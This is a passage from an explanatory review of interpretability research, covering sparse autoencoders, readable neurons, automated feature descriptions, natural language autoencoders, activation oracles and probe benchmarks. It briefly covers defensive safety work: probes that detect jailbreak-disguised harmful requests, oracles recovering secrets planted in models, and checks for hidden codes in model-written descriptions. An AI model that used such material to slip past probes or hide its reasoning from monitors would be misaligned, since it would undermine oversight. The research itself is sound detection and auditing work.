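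Even a random transformer gives each token its own starting vector, and the residual stream carries much of that vector through the layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for the word "the", and anyone who reads the examples that activate it can accurately describe what it represents, even though the network did not have to learn anything to produce the pattern. Autoencoders may also find interpretable features in random transformers because text already contains many sparse properties in superposition, and random layers mostly preserve them.

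Some entries in dictionaries for trained models clearly reflect learned computation, particularly those that respond to an abstract property across many different words. But an average interpretability score can't distinguish these from entries for single tokens, so a comparison with a random network is a useful control. It serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags did for probes.

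*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the network unchanged and compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the patterns of activity were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts from a few dictionary entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

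These baselines are not entirely random, because training could still adjust the parts the researchers had not fixed. An entry with an arbitrary output direction might learn to fire on a recognisable set of texts. Even so, the narrow gaps make high scores weak evidence that training found the network's own directions. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well with mostly wrong features, at least on data of this kind.

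### Reading the neurons directly

One way to avoid choosing a dictionary is to study the network's own neurons. Researchers had largely given up on this approach because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that they had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce.

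Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape they share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It also reports that a 30 October revision of the essay made the claim more precise by saying that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape connects them.

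People can find something in common between almost any two objects, so a shared shape would be weak evidence if it explained only cats and cars. The other examples make the explanation more convincing, especially the round shapes, which show that it also predicts when the neuron will not fire.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call these meanings unrelated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's description of another neuron, which responded to "pr" but also to Base64 strings and some Bengali text. The strings turned out to encode words containing "pr".

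He also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's final layer were interpretable, but that between 99 and 100 per cent were after he changed the architecture, keeping the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. These results directly challenge superposition as an explanation for that network's uninterpretable neurons, though they don't show that language models behave the same way.

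The main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. A neuron that did one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles with one job each, so the share of whole neurons with a single job could be lower than 90 per cent.

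The result also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. In the toy layer, the first neuron has a value of 1 for French prose, 1.6 for a French contract and 0.6 for an English contract. An auditor who ignored values below 0.7 would conclude that the neuron detects French. Including values down to 0.5 would show that it also responds to contracts. Neither audit would show whether later layers use the neuron alone or combine it with the second neuron to cancel out its response to contracts.

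Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in 2023, but Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, using GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. Cammarata judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error would usually shift that figure by no more than about 4 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning, since better tools and a more generous standard would both raise the figure.

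### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A description such as "V shapes, including cats and cars" may be true but too broad to predict what the neuron contributes to a particular decision.

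His other objection would apply even if the descriptions were good. Knowing some of what a neuron does may not be enough to understand it fully, because neurons can have different effects in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

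The same summary includes two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a short label for every neuron would still leave out most of how the neurons interact to produce an output.

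Cammarata replies that labels become more useful as they accumulate, because each explanation limits the possible explanations of connected neurons. He also argues that a broad concept such as deception is only a starting point, since the units behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers would have to discover. He describes one neuron that tracks the satisfaction of finding that a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, a concept that researchers would be unlikely to think of probing for.

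Curt Tigges and coauthors released the technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November 2026. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), describes the paper's test of how many neurons a model needs. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons in every layer and set the rest to zero. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They left one always-active expert untouched, so more than those 320 neurons were available.

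According to inneratom-ai, all of the paper's sparsity figures come from that one model. The follow-up study therefore measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent limit. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, explaining a single prediction would require accounting for more neurons in a larger model.

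## Putting discovered features into words

Neurons and dictionary entries help explain a prediction only if someone can say what each one does. An unsupervised method returns just a direction and, for each input, a number. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs where the number is high and describes them using concepts they already have, so they might give a familiar label to a feature that nobody had specified. In the toy layer, a reader who finds contracts among the texts that activate v will label it "legal contracts". If v responds to sentences that make one obligation conditional on another, that label is nearly right but omits the condition, which is the unfamiliar part.

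### Automated interpretation

People can't read a dictionary with millions of entries, so researchers have language models describe each entry and score the descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses dictionary entries to recognise machine-written text, describes one such procedure.

1. Record a feature's strongest activation in each document. Sort the documents where it is active into groups from weak to strong, and put the inactive documents in a group of their own.
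2. Sample documents from every group, cut each one down to a short passage around its strongest token, and mark any token whose activation exceeds a tenth of the feature's maximum.
3. Show the passages to a language model, labelled by group, and ask for a description of at most 20 words.
4. Give the description to a language model along with a set of documents, and ask it to guess each document's group. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true groups.

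The weak examples matter because the strongest ones can be unrepresentative. The first neuron in the toy layer responds most strongly to French contracts, so a model given only its top examples would miss its response to French prose and English contracts.

Other pipelines score descriptions by simulation or detection. In simulation, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the model only judges whether each passage activates the feature, which takes less compute, and the score is an AUROC. The paper attributes most of the variation in interpretation scores to choices in the pipeline, so scores from two studies may not be comparable even if both use the same dictionary.

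A good score may not depend on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests this by training a small text encoder to predict which tokens activate a feature, once with the description and once with a blank in its place. Any accuracy with the blank comes from regularities in the test data. For example, if most features were active on rare words, the encoder could score well by always predicting rare words, regardless of the description.

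### Too broad or too narrow

Suppose a dictionary entry is active only on legal contracts. A detection test uses ten contracts and ten random texts, one of which is a formal letter. The table gives invented results for three descriptions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of contracts and the share of random texts that the judge classifies correctly. For the last column, a language model writes ten new texts to fit each description, and the researcher counts how many activate the entry.

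| Description | Contracts matched | Other texts matched | Balanced accuracy | New texts that activate the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Formal writing | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.95 | 2 of 10 |
| Employment contracts | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.65 | 10 of 10 |

"Formal writing" scores almost perfectly on detection because random text contains little formal writing. If the other ten texts had all been formal letters, it would have scored 0.5. "Employment contracts" scores badly on detection but perfectly on generation. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly notes that standard metrics based on matching examples give high scores to slightly broad descriptions, while those based on generating examples give high scores to slightly narrow ones. Using both kinds of test catches more errors than using either alone.

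Some studies instead compare a new description with an existing one, which can also reward the wrong level of detail. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In the judge's instructions, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" scored 4 out of 5 against the reference description "references to music", and the judge had to choose 5 if unsure between 4 and 5. Some generosity is reasonable because two correct descriptions can use different words. But a lenient judge would barely distinguish a feature for jazz from a feature for music, which are different discoveries.

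High scores can also hide exceptions. The entry for words starting with "S" did not activate on "short", but this would lower its score only slightly in any of these tests, because "short" is a small fraction of such words.

### What activates a feature and what it does

Describing a feature from the texts that activate it shows when the feature is active but not how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore evaluates each description with two tests. The first measures how well the description captures the inputs that activate the feature. The second amplifies the feature while the model generates text and checks whether the description fits that text better than text generated with a different feature amplified.

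Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that an accurate description of a feature's effect in one prompt may not apply in the next. They borrow the distinction between values and pointers from programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying whichever word followed the same phrase earlier in the prompt. The same copying operation can raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

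To measure this, they encoded an activation with a sparse autoencoder and reconstructed it with and without one feature. They ran the rest of the model on both reconstructions and subtracted one set of logits from the other. They repeated this for up to 64 prompts per feature and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of these differences. The average is 1 if removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

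Researchers looked for pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B using four tasks: copying, applying labels defined in the prompt, completing rules about invented words, and translating. They kept features that were active in at least 90 per cent of examples. Removing nine of these features from one dictionary reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. But of the 239 features selected across all tasks and dictionaries, only three had a consistent direction of effect. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and most of the rest fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined.

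Value-like features had more structured effects, though these usually spread over several directions. Of 10,632 such features with enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues tested one layer of one small model, and the counts depend on their thresholds. Still, the copying result suggests that automated interpretation can miss what some features do, because a language model that reads the texts where a copying feature is active will look for a shared subject, and there may not be one.

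### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in prose, without using a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers take an activation *h* from a middle-to-late layer of the original model, whose weights stay fixed.
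2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs, *z*.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z* without seeing *h* or the original text, and a learned map turns its last activation into an estimate, ĥ.
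4. Training minimises the average squared error, |h − ĥ|².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the activation as the target. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words. For the open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation, gave higher rewards to those with lower reconstruction error, and adjusted the verbaliser to make the better ones more likely.

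In the toy layer, the activation for a French contract is (1.6, 0.8). Suppose the verbaliser writes "French text" and the reconstructor returns u = (1, 0). The squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If it writes "a contract in French" and the reconstructor returns (1.6, 0.8), the error is zero. The reward therefore favours mentioning the contract, although nobody asked about contracts. (The real method also scales every activation to length one.)

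This objective doesn't require readable text. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They therefore began with supervised training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also helped keep the verbaliser's text readable.

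This stage reintroduces human ideas about features. The prompt to Opus listed possible kinds of feature, including syntax, genre and narrative momentum, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduced unknown biases. The style of the summaries persisted through later training. The method needs no labels for what an activation contains, but it starts from another model's guesses.

The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

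FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean of h|²)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The supervised stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still did not convey 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

### Are the descriptions accurate?

Descriptions generally became more informative as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and scores generally rose during training. Some gains were small, such as from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task with Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests can compare stages of training but don't show that NLAs reveal anything that couldn't be learned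 from the text.

Editing a description gives more direct evidence. When Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description included "rabbit" before the model began the line. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, reconstructed both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions. This worked about half the time, with some odd completions, but because the edit contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have promoted that word.

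Another edit avoided this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Opus answer with an odd number more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

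The descriptions also contain false statements. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a "substantial rate" that stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the input text, and no one can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

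*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction is the wrong test of accuracy, because a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If the verbaliser called every contract "a recipe" and the reconstructor learned to turn "a recipe" into v, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. The supervised stage makes a substitution this large unlikely but doesn't prevent smaller ones.

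Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes worsened reconstruction only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. The invented code would survive these changes, however, because "cooking instructions" would still lead the reconstructor to v. A reconstructor that had not trained alongside the verbaliser should not share the code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses this idea to audit 1,517 individual claims from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, comparing the original reconstructor's scores with those of an independent one.

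The amount of computation required limits how widely researchers can use the method. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses both computation and accuracy by training NLAs on activations averaged over many positions and adding supervision to discourage unsupported claims.

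### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions in a system prompt, such as the required tone. Others came from seven existing classification datasets, turned into questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In a third group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations, a task that provides unlimited training data without human labels.

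The researchers insert each activation *v* at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt. After the second layer, they add it to the placeholder's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

h' = h + |h| × v/|v|

Training took only ten hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters. The oracles also generalised beyond their training questions. For example, they recovered secrets that other researchers had trained into models.

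A question can reveal a property that a summary leaves out, but only if someone thinks to ask it. The question also gives the oracle a cue. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian can guess a plausible answer, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10 per cent. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation involving memorable brand names, which were unrelated to the query.

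Oracles can also succeed by text inversion, reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make this less useful by writing questions about later parts of a model's reasoning and supplying only activations from earlier parts. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. Invented answers remained common. On a secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6 per cent of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases had that much agreement.

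Bauer and colleagues expect NLA training to become the better starting point for oracles. But in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results, oracles that started from simple training on preceding words often did about as well and took less compute to train.

### The J-space

NLAs and oracles train one model to describe another's activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measure which words an activation makes the model itself more likely to say. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change in the residual stream at one layer and calculates its effect on the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over token positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general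 disposition to say a word. The reading for an activation *h* is

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

where W converts the final activation into scores for the vocabulary and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The output is a ranked list of tokens. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was copying a sentence about a painting under instructions to think about citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list in several layers.

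Each token in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

That small part has a large influence on what the model reports. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space component, with a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. When they swapped items along the J-space component, the substitute was among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped along the remainder, scaled to the same size.

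Models also use information that does not appear in the J-space. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked to continue the passage, it chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the top readings. When it was asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions in the passage. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues highlight a similar result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Replacing Spanish with French in the J-space made the model say that a Spanish passage was in French, but it kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic therefore says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and simple recall.

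### Information that words leave out

These results support the objection that verbal tools return only what a language model can already put into words. The 10 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it misses many concepts that take several words to express. An NLA also reads the whole activation, so it may describe information that the original model uses but can't report. It can also describe an unnamed concept by combining familiar words, as Cammarata did for the satisfaction of finding that a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one.

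The main reply to the objection is that reconstruction penalises omissions, as it did when the verbaliser failed to mention the contract. But the penalty depends on how much of the activation the omission affects and how often. If the verbaliser never mentioned a feature that accounts for a tenth of the variance in one activation out of ten thousand, the FVE would fall by only about 0.00001. Training may therefore give the verbaliser little incentive to mention a rare feature, even one that matters for safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be impossible to verbalise, such as a hidden behaviour's trigger that the model can recognise but not describe.

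Reconstruction also does not penalise a description for omitting what the reconstructor can supply. For example, some models arrange the days of the week on a circle. The verbaliser can write "Tuesday", and a reconstructor that has learned where Tuesday lies can return the right point. If this works for all seven days, the error is zero even though no description mentions the circle.

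## Comparing the methods when the concept is known and when it is not

Researchers usually test probes, dictionaries and verbal tools in different ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A direct comparison gives several methods the same task and scores them by the same measure. This is fairly easy when the concept is known, because answers can be checked against labels. Researchers have run many such comparisons between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and supervised methods, and the supervised methods have won most of them. Comparisons on unknown concepts are fewer and harder to score.

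### Why a dictionary might help a probe

A researcher can detect a concept with an SAE by picking one dictionary entry that seems to match the concept and reading that entry's strength, or by training a probe on the strengths of a few entries instead of on the activation itself.

The toy layer shows why a probe on dictionary entries might beat an ordinary one. When three quarters of the French texts but one quarter of the others were contracts, the difference in means misclassified a strongly worded English contract as French. An ideal dictionary has one entry for French and one for contract wording. The average strength of the French entry differs by 1 between the two groups, and that of the contract entry by 0.5. A probe limited to the entry with the largest difference therefore uses only the French entry and classifies the English contract correctly.

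Restricting the probe to a few entries amounts to assuming that the concept depends on few features, which should help most when labels are scarce or biased. The restricted probe also works only if the right entry exists. For example, if absorption had stopped the French entry from firing on French contracts, the same probe would miss three quarters of the French texts.

### 113 classification tasks

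In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each text, they took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. To build the SAE probes, they encoded this activation with an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five baselines that use the activation directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

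Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines and SAE probes together, then compared the two choices on the test data. Reporting the best test score from many SAE probes would have favoured SAEs by chance. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe from the larger set in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding options can lower test performance because a method sometimes does well on validation data by luck.

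They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, so for that test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

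In eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The entry did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but did not indicate that the entry would fail on French.

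Reading the entries did reveal faults in the datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, an entry that fired mostly on punctuation scored 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But an ordinary logistic regression probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. Another entry flagged ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled grammatical. Logistic regression also found many of these, although the single entry was more accurate on sentences whose labels a majority of three language models had rejected.

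An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each entry's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 of the tasks and found that it raised the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the apparent advantage came from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with baselines that made less use of it.

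### Harmful requests in new disguises

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test. They trained probes to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question.

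The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions. They expected an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a probe on a few dictionary entries not to.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data, while the best single SAE dictionary entry did worse. Probes that used five or more entries were nearly perfect on the original kind of data but lost more accuracy on the new kind than the linear probe did. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts narrowed the gap but did not close it.

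The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used dictionary entries to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as closing brackets. Without that step, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets. The team thought that simpler methods would probably have found the problem eventually. After this project and parallel results from other groups, it moved most of its effort away from SAEs.

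### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma models. The concepts were existing descriptions of SAE entries, so each supposedly had a matching entry. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses as training data. The detection test also included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense.

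To test steering, each method altered the model while it answered everyday instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the instruction therefore scores zero.

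The table gives averages over the four sites. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for detection and steering at the same time.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
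| SAE, entry that supplied the description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, entry chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs came well behind at detection when researchers chose dictionary entries by their descriptions. Using the training labels to choose the entry raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from picking the wrong entry rather than from the dictionary lacking a suitable one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatically written descriptions are part of the problem, since they tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract properties. A simple word count scored 0.914 without using the model's internals, which suggests that many of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary.

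The steering results are less one-sided than the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests. Prompting and fine-tuning did far better than nearly every method that added a direction. Among the directions, difference in means beat the SAE in 58.7 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half, but the SAE beat the linear probe. The probe's loss to the SAE fits the toy example, in which the best direction for detecting French also removed contract wording when added to an activation.

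SAEs also did worse than other methods in two other tests from 2024. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, again used the task of completing a sentence with the right name. It compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary built from labels for the names and their positions. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but the supervised dictionary gave better control over the model's answers. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a model unlearn knowledge relevant to biological weapons by fixing the strengths of related SAE dictionary entries. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this was less effective than existing unlearning methods.

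At least one result favours SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which, when labelled data were scarce, switching off SAE entries was the best way to stop a model writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The DeepMind team regards this as a niche case, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

### Choosing better entries

Low steering scores may also reflect the choice of entry, since an entry that activates on a concept may have little influence on whether the model mentions it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov separated these two roles in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025). For each entry, they found the words its direction most directly promotes in the model's output. The input score measures how well these words match the texts that activate the entry, and the output score measures how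 well they match what the model writes when the entry is amplified. Entries with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

This helps explain an odd result in AxBench, where using labels to choose the entry greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The labels identified entries that respond to the concept, which are not necessarily the ones that produce it.

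*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the entries with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the best set for steering. Other entries that pointed in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour often steered about as well. The paper attributes this to feature splitting and suggests adding these neighbouring entries to the set.

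In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the strongest reply to AxBench so far. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched a tag such as "baseball" to an entry if the entry fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. After discarding rare tags and entries with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 forums. On several forums, steering with these entries scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

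Their test is easier than AxBench in one important respect. In AxBench the concept is fixed and a method has to find a direction for it, while this procedure searches for pairs of concepts and entries that fit each other. Someone who needed to steer towards a particular concept might not find it among the 50. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the AxBench descriptions, so some of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts. But when the judge rated only how well each answer expressed the concept, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. This supports Jørgensen and Hansen's main claim that the right entries affect what the model writes about.

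They also found that dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding, although requiring a close match with human tags may already remove most of the entries that filtering by output score would remove.

The output score needs no labels, since it depends only on an entry's direction and on what the model writes when the entry is amplified. The other two improvements add supervision, because Jørgensen and Hansen needed tags and the search for neighbours needed a probe. A researcher with that much labelled data could also train a direction from scratch.

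### What sparse probing can show about a dictionary

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed the conclusion DeepMind drew from its test on harmful requests. DeepMind had presented the test as evidence about whether SAEs break activations into a complete set of clear concepts. Marks argued that it instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the decomposition is, so even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

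The toy layer partly supports his view. The ideal dictionary's encoder for French points in the same direction as the best ordinary probe, so even a perfect decomposition has no advantage over a probe trained on good data. A tie between the two methods would therefore not be evidence against the SAE.

The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe, however, and a dictionary with a perfect entry for the concept would at least have matched it. Nanda made this point in his reply, saying he would have been content if the SAEs had come close, but he took a large gap to mean that they had failed to find the right concept. He acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, a correct dictionary could still need many entries to reproduce what one probe does, so the result does not settle whether the decomposition is bad. It does show that the linear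 probe is the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

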